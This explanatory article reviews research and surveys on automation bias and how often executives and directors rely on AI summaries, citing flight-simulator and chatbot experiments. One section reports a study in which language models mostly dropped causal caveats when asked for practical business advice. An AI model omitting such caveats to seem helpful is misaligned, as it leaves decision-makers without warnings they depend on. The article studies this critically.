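# Automation bias and over-reliance on AI summaries in executive and product decisions

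## What are automation bias and over-reliance on AI?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and to discount evidence against it or fail to look for any. Psychologists studied it among pilots in the 1990s. It now matters in office work too, because managers can have a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) summarise the documents they base decisions on.

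Suppose an executive has to decide whether to launch a product in a new country. Her company has bought a 120-page market report, but she reads only a one-page AI summary of it. The summary describes a healthy growth rate, a successful customer trial and a few weak competitors, so she approves the launch. It omits the analysts' warning on page 87 that the trial customers got the product free, so nobody knows yet whether people will pay for it.

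Her mistake is an omission error: she missed a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error means acting on wrong advice from a system. She would have made one if the summary had falsely said, for instance, that the largest competitor had left the country, and she had set her price accordingly. *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA on a programme of experiments, describes people who make commission errors as following the machine without checking its advice against other available information, or even when other information contradicts it. By this description, a mistake is a commission error only if the person had other information to consult.

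Complacency is a failure to monitor a system closely enough to notice when it goes wrong, because the operator assumes it is working. An executive who checked her first ten summaries against their sources, found them sound and then stopped checking has become complacent, even if no later summary is faulty. She shows automation bias when she makes a decision by siding with the summary over other evidence, or without looking for any other evidence.

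Over-reliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong, or without a check that the decision called for. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar two-part definition and treats over-reliance as a behavior and trust as a state of mind. For example, an executive may distrust AI summaries but still rely on one because the meeting starts in ten minutes.

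Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which people reject AI output that is right and would have improved the decision, as they sometimes do after seeing an algorithm err. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires being able to tell the difference. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will perform well but is only complying.

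These definitions are strict because they make over-reliance depend on whether the output was right. A manager who accepts 100 answers from a system that is right 99 times has over-relied once, even if checking all 100 would have cost more than the error did. Under the part about missing checks, however, the executive's approval is over-reliance even if the product sells well, provided one agrees that somebody should open the report before a company enters a new country. People will differ on that because they judge the stakes differently.

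### Where the concept came from

By the 1990s, cockpit computers could fly the aircraft, calculate fuel-efficient routes, diagnose malfunctions and recommend what to do about them. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) observed that such aids often short-circuited decision-making, even among very experienced people. They used "automation bias" for the errors that follow when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one usually works because automated aids are generally accurate. Skitka argued that relying on this shortcut was how aids meant to reduce human error could create new kinds of error. In one simulated-flight experiment, students with an automated aid did better overall than students without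 one, but missed more of the few events that the aid failed to announce.

The term has since spread well beyond aviation, and many writers now use it for the tendency behind the errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term to AI systems and links the bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

Researchers had typically treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. The review found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. The person's attention shifts to the work that only they can do. If the machine then errs, they may not have taken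 in the information that would have exposed the error, and so may follow bad advice or miss what the machine missed. Each time they look away and nothing goes wrong, looking away seems more reasonable, which strengthens the habit. Psychologists call this learned carelessness.

Inattention is only part of the explanation. Skitka had distinguished two ways people make commission errors. They may never look for other evidence, or they may see it and give the machine's version more weight. In the second case, they have paid attention and still decide badly. Parasuraman and Manzey did not deny that automation bias is a bias in decision-making, but argued that it also depends on the attentional processes involved in complacency.

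Their review found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. They also said that the outcome depends on the person, the situation and the system, so some people should do better than others. For example, in a 1998 cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it.

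How far this applies to executives must be inferred, because the studies came mainly from fields such as aviation and medicine. An executive who has to get through twelve board papers before lunch, with an AI summary of each, is under a comparable kind of load, and the finding about experts gives little reason to think seniority would protect her. But reading prose differs from watching gauges, most of all in what the reader can see.

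### How a summary differs from a recommendation

In Skitka's flight task, participants could detect a wrong automated message by checking the gauges on the same screen. The experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate.

An executive can compare a recommendation, such as "launch in spring", with whatever evidence she holds, but when she reads a summary, the summary is her evidence. If it leaves out the warning on page 87 of the report, she will see no reason on the page to doubt the trial. She can read slowly, question the logic and ask her colleagues for objections, but if they have all read the same summary, they may find nothing wrong either, because a summary with a gap can read as smoothly as one without. To catch the omission, she would have to go back to the 120-page report with no hint of where to look. A false statement is somewhat easier to deal with because it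 is on the page for someone to query.

A reader may also be less guarded with a summary than with a recommendation. Research on advice-taking distinguishes advice that favours an option from advice that only gives information about the options, and early findings suggest that decision-makers prefer the informational kind. A summary looks informational, but one that lists three reasons to launch and none to wait steers its reader about as firmly as an outright recommendation would.

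Reading summaries is not in itself a mistake. Executives relied on summaries by their staff long before language models existed, and staff leave things out too. But the caveats that bear on a decision need to reach the person making it, and there is some evidence that the way a manager phrases a request can keep them out of the summary.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google six scenarios about companies' use of generative AI. Each scenario described a correlation that the data could not show to be causal, for instance because there was no control group or because the causation might run the other way. A careful answer would acknowledge this, name the specific problem and propose further checks. The models gave such answers in 91.7% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, when Okumura framed the request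 as academic scrutiny, but in 6.7% to 18.3% when he asked for practical advice on the same figures. Of 200 responses to prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or a supporting rationale, only one kept the caution.

A short follow-up asking the model to reconsider its judgement in terms of causal relationships restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases. The models could therefore produce the caveat, but a manager who asked for advice in the ordinary way would seldom have seen it, and she would have to suspect a problem before she thought to ask. Okumura tested models, not readers, on one business topic, and the task was to give advice on a statistical finding, not to condense a long document. We therefore can't infer from his figures how often executives miss such caveats in practice, or whether they would heed them.

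### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments on reliance borrow a design that psychologists developed for advice between people. The participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Where the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

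Suppose a product manager forecasts sales of 100 units, sees an AI forecast of 140, and revises his own to 130. He has moved 30 of the 40 units toward the AI's forecast, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the advice, and 1 would mean he adopted it fully. If the advice equals his first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

A high weight can be justified. The revision cut his error from 35 to 5 if sales come to 135, but raised it from 5 to 25 if they come to 105. Over many forecasts, the best weight depends on who is more accurate. When neither forecaster leans high or low on average and their errors are unrelated, the blend with the smallest expected squared error gives the AI a weight equal to the manager's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Two equally accurate forecasters should therefore each get 0.5.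 A weight of 0.75 is right when the AI's error variance is a third of the manager's, and too high when it is more than a third.

For choices between options, researchers count how often people accept and reject the AI's recommendations. For example, a manager might make 100 decisions, each between a right option and a wrong one. The AI recommends the right option 80 times and the wrong one 20 times. She accepts 76 of the right recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones.

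| | AI right (80 decisions) | AI wrong (20 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 76 correct | 16 errors (over-reliance) |
| She rejects | 4 errors (under-reliance) | 4 correct |

She caught 4 of the AI's errors but rejected 4 of its right answers, so her score is 76 plus 4, or 80. The AI would have scored the same without her, and she would have saved the time she spent on the review. Being more suspicious would not necessarily have helped, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one. If she rejected 10% of the right answers, she would lose 8 correct decisions and would need to catch 40% of the wrong answers to break even.

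A manager who agrees with an AI in 92 of 100 decisions may be showing automation bias, but her agreement rate would be the same if she had reached those decisions without seeing the AI's answers. Separating influence from coincidence requires knowing what she thought before she saw them.

*Knowing About Knowing* sets out formulas for this. Suppose that before seeing any advice the manager had already chosen the AI's option in 70 decisions, 60 where it was right and 10 where it was wrong, and that she stayed with those choices. Advice could then have changed her mind only in the other 30:

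- In 20 of them the AI was right. She switched to its answer 16 times and kept her own 4 times. Her relative AI reliance, the share of these cases in which she took the good advice, is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8.
- In 10 of them the AI was wrong. She kept her own right answer 4 times and gave it up 6 times. Her relative self-reliance, the share in which she held on to a right answer, is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer. Here it is 22 ÷ 30, or 73%. She would have got 70 decisions right on her own, so the advice improved her score by 10. It also led her to abandon 6 right answers, and a researcher would look for automation bias in those cases. She accepted 10 other wrong answers, but she had already made the same mistakes unaided.

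Researchers do not agree on how to count those 10. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists the eight possible combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers. The traditional view counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, so this manager's rate is 16 in 20, or 80%. A rival view considers only the cases where the first answer and the advice differed, which makes her rate 6 in 10, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each view and two using a third approach, so rates from different experiments may not be comparable. They also classed the participants in 20 of the 22 studies as novices, which is a reason to be careful about applying any of these rates to senior managers.

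All these measures suit advice given as one number or one choice after the person has already answered. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models rarely give advice this simple. A reader may accept an argument but reject the recommendation it supports, or trust the general direction of a text but doubt one of its figures. In either case, it isn't clear whether the reader has relied on the output.

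The summary's effect is also hard to measure for the executive with the market report, because she read the summary before forming an answer of her own. A researcher would have to compare people like her who read the summary with others who read the full report, and look for decision flips, which are changes in the preferred decision caused by reading a summary instead of its source. A flip would show that the summary affected the decision, but whether it made the decision worse would depend on what the full report supported.

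## How often do executives and directors use AI summaries?

Surveys from 2026 suggest that AI summaries are common in boardrooms. Depending on the survey, between about three in ten and half of directors had used AI to summarise board papers. Between 73% and 92% had used it for some kind of board work, which could include drafting an email or looking up an unfamiliar topic.

Directors oversee a company's managers and approve its largest decisions, relying mostly on papers that the managers send before each meeting. These papers can run to hundreds of pages. In Diligent Institute and Corporate Board Member's *A pulse check on AI in the boardroom* (2025), the lawyer Keith Enright imagines a director who puts a 700-page set of papers into ChatGPT and asks for a five-page overview to read on the plane. He was describing a possibility, and his main concern was confidentiality.

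### How many directors use AI at all

*AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026), a Norwegian School of Economics study, reports the largest survey of directors, with 777 usable responses collected in January and February 2026. Of the 717 people who answered the question on AI use, 73% used it in their board work, but only 19.5% did so often; the other users did so occasionally or were still experimenting. The survey went out through board associations, software customers and LinkedIn groups with a combined reach of about 70,000 people, so roughly one in ninety gave a usable response. People who answer a survey about AI tend to be interested in AI, and 57% of these respondents used it daily, though not necessarily for board work. The study therefore treats its adoption figures as an upper bound for Norwegian board members. About a third of the respondents sat on the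 boards of associations, foundations, housing cooperatives and similar bodies, which rarely face the same decisions as a large company.

American figures are higher. According to Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, 82% of 104 directors of US public companies had used generative AI in their board work in the previous six months. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and the magazine does not explain how it chose the directors. The highest figure, 92% over six months, is for the directors in OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), which closed on 1 June. OnBoard surveyed 531 "governance professionals", including chief executives, company secretaries and administrators as well as directors. It does not say how many were directors or how it recruited the respondents.

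Three of these surveys involved a seller of board software. Orgbrain co-produced the Norwegian one, and Diligent co-produced the one with 104 directors. Schindlinger (2026) presents Diligent's results in *Boardroom AI use is rising faster than board oversight*, on a web page that also advertises a product called AI Board Member. OnBoard's report ends by promoting OnBoard AI as the secure alternative to the consumer tools the report warns about. The numbers may still be accurate, but a company that surveys its own contacts will tend to reach people who already like software, and it benefits if directors believe that their peers have all started using AI.

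Diligent and Corporate Board Member describe the 82% as a rise from 66% in September 2025, but some of that rise may come from a change in the question. The earlier survey asked directors how often they were using AI, and its 66% included 31% who were only "dabbling". The later survey counted any use within six months, so its 82% would include a director who tried ChatGPT once in that period and gave up.

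Company secretaries and other governance staff often don't know whether directors use AI. Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed corporate secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff in March and April 2026 for *Board use of AI* (2026). Of the 73 who answered for public companies, 71% were unsure whether directors had used AI for meeting-related work. This is compatible with the 82%, because directors can use personal accounts without telling anyone. In Norway, only 23% of respondents had AI tools from the organisation for board use. Directors' own answers are therefore better evidence than other people's, although directors may understate use that their company has not approved.

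### How many use it to summarise board papers

Corporate Board Member reports that roughly 30% of its directors had used AI to summarise board books (the packs of papers for a meeting) or other meeting materials. OnBoard's figure for summarising is 54%, but that is a share of the directors who use AI, while the 30% is a share of all directors, users or not. Putting both on the same base takes one multiplication:

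share of all directors who summarise = share who use AI × share of users who summarise

For OnBoard this gives 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50% of all directors. In the Norwegian survey, 40% of those who answered the question on uses had AI pre-read or summarise board materials. 513 people answered that question, which is close to the number of AI users in the sample, so it seems to have gone only to users. If so, about 29% of all respondents used AI this way.

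| Survey | Who answered | Any AI use in board work | Summarising, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Norwegian board members, early 2026 | 73% | about 29% |
| Corporate Board Member | 104 US public-company directors, mid-2026 | 82% in six months | about 30% |
| OnBoard | Directors among 531 governance professionals, mid-2026 | 92% in six months | about 50% |
| Deloitte | Governance staff at 73 US-listed and other public companies, spring 2026 | 71% unsure | at most 21% knew of it |

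The different bases explain only a little of the gap between the two American surveys of directors, because 20 points remain after adjusting for them. Wording probably explains some more. OnBoard's category covers "board books, reports, or documents", so a director who had AI condense one industry report would count even if they had never used it to summarise a board paper. The mix of organisations doesn't explain the gap, because OnBoard's figure is even higher, at 62%, among directors of commercial organisations, who most resemble the other survey's respondents. The remaining explanations are chance and how the surveys recruited respondents. I would put more weight on three in ten than on half, because two surveys with known numbers of respondents found that share, though neither drew a random sample.

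None of these percentages measures how often directors read summaries, because someone who has summarised a single paper counts the same as someone who does it before every meeting.

These surveys also miss directors who read AI summaries but don't generate them. Comments from Deloitte's respondents suggest that some of the AI use they knew about was by managers or governance staff preparing board papers. Half of OnBoard's respondents said AI had made preparing board materials more efficient. A director who has never used ChatGPT may still be basing decisions on text it wrote, and may have no way of knowing.

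### Chief executives and product managers

The best data on chief executives are more reliable than any on directors, but less specific. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used existing business panels designed to represent each country's firms. Central banks run three of the panels. Staff for the American and British panels recruit participants by telephone to confirm their identities, and do not pay them.

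These precautions matter because people who take paid online surveys sometimes claim jobs they do not have. Yotzov and colleagues cite earlier research in which impostors could make up more than 80% of respondents when a survey sought a rare group such as executives. They also note that estimates of how many firms use AI have ranged from about 9% in an official American survey to 88% in a paid online one, although the surveys were also at least a year apart.

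In a typical week, 28% of the executives said they did not use AI, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. The average was about 1.5 hours, and in the American and British data chief executives used it more than finance chiefs did. In Britain, where the panel had asked the same question in early 2025, the share who did not use AI fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year. This drop makes the reported growth among directors easier to believe, though the size of that growth is uncertain.

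The executives reported how many hours they used AI but not what they used it for, so we can't determine from the survey how many read AI summaries. Hours of use are also a poor measure of AI's influence on decisions. A model can condense a long report in under a minute, so an executive who uses AI for half an hour a week could base several decisions on its summaries, while another could spend five hours using it to polish speeches.

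None of these surveys reports figures for product managers. Product managers make smaller and more frequent decisions than directors do, so the boardroom percentages should not be applied to them.

### How many boards have rules

Formal rules on directors' use of AI are uncommon, although the exact share depends on what counts as a rule. In the survey of 104 US directors, 54% reported no guidance and only 6% had a formal policy specific to the board. Another 24% came under a company-wide policy and 15% had an informal one, according to Morrison's *AI*, a post for the Society for Corporate Governance. Of the public companies that answered Deloitte's question, 51% had no board-specific policy, guidance or practice. OnBoard found that 63% of boards had no formal policy, including 25% that were drafting one. In Norway, 14% of respondents had clear guidelines, compared with 25% on the boards of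 large companies.

Existing company rules on AI more often cover protecting information than checking accuracy. In Deloitte's survey, 28% of public companies had guidance on security, confidentiality or legal privilege, and 26% had guidance on acceptable use. Only 8%, about six of 72, expected directors to review AI output, validate its sources or check its accuracy.

An AI policy may not discourage directors from using AI summaries. OnBoard found that 50% of directors on boards with no policy used AI to summarise board books, against 80% on boards that enforced one. It interprets this as policy bringing higher-stakes uses "into scope". That is possible, but only 32 respondents in the whole survey had an enforced policy, and OnBoard acknowledges that their boards were more likely to be large and corporate. These directors may use AI summaries more because their papers are longer.

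### Do they check what they read?

In the Norwegian survey, 69% named the accuracy and reliability of AI output as a concern, about the same share as named data security. CGIUKI's *New research*, based on more than 600 responses from British and Irish governance professionals in 2024, found that 74% were concerned about AI-generated content in corporate reporting. But directors who worry about accuracy may still not open the original paper, and none of the four board surveys published a figure for how many directors open it.

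In OnBoard's survey, 14% of respondents said inconsistent or unreliable AI outputs had made their board less effective. The figure may be low because the summaries were good or because few people compared them with their sources.

Only 13% of Norwegian board members were comfortable with AI as a decision-maker, against 53% with AI as decision support. The authors regard this as a principled position about human judgement, but it offers less protection than it seems to. They class summarising as a bounded, repetitive task, yet choosing which of 700 pages a director will see takes judgement. A director who would never let AI vote may still let it make that choice.

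The closest evidence on scrutiny comes from ordinary office workers. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described up to three real tasks, said whether they had thought critically while doing them, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the 936 usable examples.

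The more confident people were that the AI could do a task, the less likely they were to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (coefficient −0.69). For a person with a 59% chance of reporting it, one more point would mean a chance of about 42%, other things being equal. Confidence in one's own ability to do the task was associated with odds about 30% higher per point, and confidence in one's ability to evaluate the AI's answer with odds about 36% higher. General trust in AI made no detectable difference. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) concludes from this pattern that the effect of confidence depends on what a person is confident about.

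There is little reason to assume that these estimates apply to senior executives. Lee and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of those participants, 72% were under 35, and seven people were 55 or older. A senior executive may well be confident in both the AI and her own ability. If the estimates did apply to her, a one-point increase in both would still lower the odds by about a third.

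It is also unclear what causes what. Confidence in the AI may make people check less, but people who rarely check also rarely find mistakes, which may keep them confident. Easy tasks could cause both the confidence and the lack of checking. In written answers, 55 participants said they had not thought critically because the task was trivial, and one of those tasks was summarising the minutes of a meeting. Others gave reasons that would be familiar to a director: 44 lacked the time, and 58 had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for instance because they did not know the subject well enough.

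Lee and colleagues did not score the AI's answers as right or wrong, so even a firm causal result would not measure over-reliance. Participants also judged their own thinking after the researchers had shown them examples of critical thinking, which may have led some to report more of it than they had done.

The board surveys show that at least a substantial minority of directors have used AI to summarize the papers they are supposed to base decisions on. They don't show whether directors rely on the summaries too much, because a director who reads the summary and then the whole paper gives the same survey answer as one who reads only the summary. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to ask directors whether they opened a particular paper and whether its summary left out anything important, though directors who never opened the paper could not answer the second question.

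## How readily do people accept wrong advice from a machine?

In experiments, people have followed between about 8% and 80% of a machine's wrong advice. Much of this range comes from how well participants could do the task alone, and from whether researchers counted all the wrong advice or only the advice people had asked for. Most participants were students, cadets or members of the public. None of the experiments tested executives, so they don't show where in the range executives would fall.

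### The 1999 flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on the subject. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA gives a fuller account.

Each student made eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. The aid announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. It handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in either way.

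Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges and map in front of them showed that the instructions were wrong. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
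|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which it failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The middle row is the total minus the first row.)

Skitka and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the unaided participants out-performed the others, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the result as cause for alarm about cockpit design. The unaided students did far better on the 12 events where the aid failed, but the students with the aid got five more right over all 100 events. Each failure cancelled out the gain from about four correct prompts. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would still have improved their overall score until it failed on about a fifth of events. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which is rarely true outside a simulator. The researchers also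 counted any response to the six unannounced events as a success, which may partly explain why unaided students did so much better on them than on the ordinary 88.

Students made these errors even though, on average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They also knew that the instruments they were ignoring were accurate. In a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, participants followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no detectable difference.

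### What later reviews found

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. They found that over-reliance depends on people's trust and attention, and also on their professional expertise, their knowledge of AI and the effort needed to check an answer. Explanations from the AI often failed to help, and sometimes increased misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

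Romeo and Conti's review is better evidence of what makes the bias stronger or weaker than of how common it is. They searched for studies of automation bias, over-reliance and cognitive bias, and researchers who study errors build tasks in which errors will occur. Romeo and Conti also left out conference papers, where much of the research on how people use computers appears.

They summarise two earlier reviews of older kinds of decision aid. Goddard and colleagues concluded in 2012 that a person's general disposition to trust was the strongest influence on reliance. Experience and confidence in one's own decision reduced reliance, while heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure increased it. In 2017, Lyell and Coiera emphasised mental load, especially the difficulty of checking whether the machine is right. They also found that people made more errors of over-reliance with an aid that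 was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If the same is true of language models, people will become less likely to catch the remaining errors as the models improve and make fewer of them.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

The flight aid gave instructions whether or not the student wanted them. People usually have to open a chatbot and ask it something, so they can choose when to depend on it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what happens when they have that choice. Their three experiments cover 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. The first had 359 participants in a university laboratory, the second had 485, partly in the laboratory and partly online, and the third had 450 online. A further 81 people repeated the first experiment online. (These samples add up to 1,375, three more than the stated total.)

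Everyone answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

Participants with the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could consult it as much or as little as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give a short explanation with either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. Because the experimenters planted the errors, the results do not depend on how well GPT-4o could solve puzzles.

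In the first experiment, the 121 people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 people who had it got 71.0% right when it was accurate, about 25 points higher, and 31.5% right when it was wrong, about 14 points lower. When people consulted the chatbot, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The last figure, often rounded to 80%, counts only the puzzles on which people opened the chatbot. People opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles. The chatbot did not cause all of those errors, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of by themselves. Shaw and Nave did not ask people for an answer before they saw the advice, so they could not count how many gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

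Their averages allow an estimate, however. Suppose that people who left the chatbot closed did as well as those who had no chatbot, and that people did not save it for the hardest puzzles. Then:

loss among those who consulted it = (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points

Of every 100 people who asked a chatbot for help and got a wrong answer, about 81 would finish with a wrong answer, but about 54 of them would have been wrong anyway. The chatbot would account for the other 27, which is still a large effect and a better measure of the harm than 80%.

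Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without access. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. A manager's confidence in a conclusion she reached with AI may therefore be a poor guide to whether she should check it.

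#### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no limit. In the third, 238 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The other 212 got neither the bonus nor the feedback. In both experiments, people attempted one puzzle, at a random position, without the chatbot, to show how they did alone.

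| Condition | Right without the chatbot | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

(The last two columns count only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.)

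Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but no more likely to follow a wrong answer. They were less likely to follow a right one, perhaps because some ran out of time to enter it. As a result, people in a hurry showed no sign of telling good advice from bad, though the drop in selectivity was small enough to be due to chance.

In the pooled data from Shaw and Nave's three experiments, an accurate chatbot raised people's scores, but time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both with it and without a chatbot. Shaw and Nave still conclude that an accurate chatbot can protect people from the effects of time pressure. Under the 30-second limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of puzzles right when it was accurate, far more than people managed alone with unlimited time, and 12.1% when it was wrong. But those people had chosen to use it, and may have differed from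 the others in other ways.

The bonus and feedback had a clearer effect. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and also followed slightly more of the right ones. Accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Because everyone in that group received both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Much of the improvement may have come from the feedback, which showed people that the chatbot made mistakes, but few strategic decisions provide feedback within seconds.

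These participants improved even more when they worked alone. With the bonus and feedback, they got 64.2% right without the chatbot and 63.3% with it, counting both its right and its wrong answers. Without the bonus and feedback, the chatbot had raised the score from 42.4% to 49.6%. A chatbot that was right half the time therefore helped people who were not trying very hard, but had no measurable effect on people who were. The scores without the chatbot come from one puzzle per person, so a difference of a few points means little.

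#### What Shaw and Nave mean by surrender

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but still thinks about the result. Across the three experiments, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but were still wrong 7.1% of the time.

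Those figures do not fully support the label "surrender". Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from people's final answers, which do not show how much thought went into them. Someone who works through the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrives at ten cents and then sees that the chatbot agrees has made a mistake but has not stopped reasoning. The chatbot's answers did change what people wrote, since results differed greatly depending on whether it was right or wrong. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

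The puzzles differ from business decisions in ways that could push the rate up or down. Participants could check any answer with a minute of arithmetic, which is easier than checking a market forecast. But most had little reason to care whether they were right, and the puzzles were designed to make a wrong answer attractive.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Accepting an answer usually takes less effort than checking it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Shaw and Nave's results also fit an explanation based on effort. People who enjoy demanding mental work were less affected by the chatbot's errors, and people rejected more wrong answers when correct answers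 paid more.

Saved effort cannot be the whole explanation, because the students in the flight simulator only had to look at another part of the screen. Perhaps they were too busy with the joystick. This would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which attention moves from the automated task to the manual ones. But the aid should then have left students more attention for the joystick, and their tracking was no better with the aid, nor did they find the session any easier. Divided attention may make the problem worse, but the problem can occur without it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people had one puzzle in front of them and no time limit, and still followed most of the wrong answers they asked for.

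Another explanation is that people see the machine as an authority. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. In the annotation experiment, people with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its errors. But the researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about people who trust AI could explain both results.

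Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested authority more directly. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 young members of the public with some university education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Describing the adviser as an AI rather than a person made no significant difference in either group. But cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested. This suggests that they responded to a claim about reliability rather than to the adviser being a machine. The public sample comes from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, in which the adviser's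 description did have significant effects, so the smaller groups may have been too small to reveal them.

People may also accept wrong advice because relying on the machine relieves them of responsibility. In the flight experiment, students who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map followed more wrong instructions (correlation 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). The sample was 39 students, and because they answered after the flights, some may have been rationalising their behaviour.

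People may also accept wrong advice because they lack confidence in their own judgement. Goddard and colleagues found that confidence reduces reliance on outside support, and the office workers whom Lee and colleagues surveyed reported more critical thinking when they were sure of their own skills. It makes sense for people who are guessing to take advice, but people who can't do a task often can't tell whether the advice is good.

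However, Romeo and Conti point out that very confident people may rely too much on an AI that agrees with them and too little on one that could correct them. For example, an executive who already wants to launch a product may look hard for flaws in a summary that advises against it, but accept a favorable one after a quick read.

### Does expertise protect people?

Kahn and colleagues report that West Point cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The cadets had more training in military decisions and scored higher on knowledge and experience of AI. The analysis uses only the easier trials, in which participants could check the aircraft against a visual guide.

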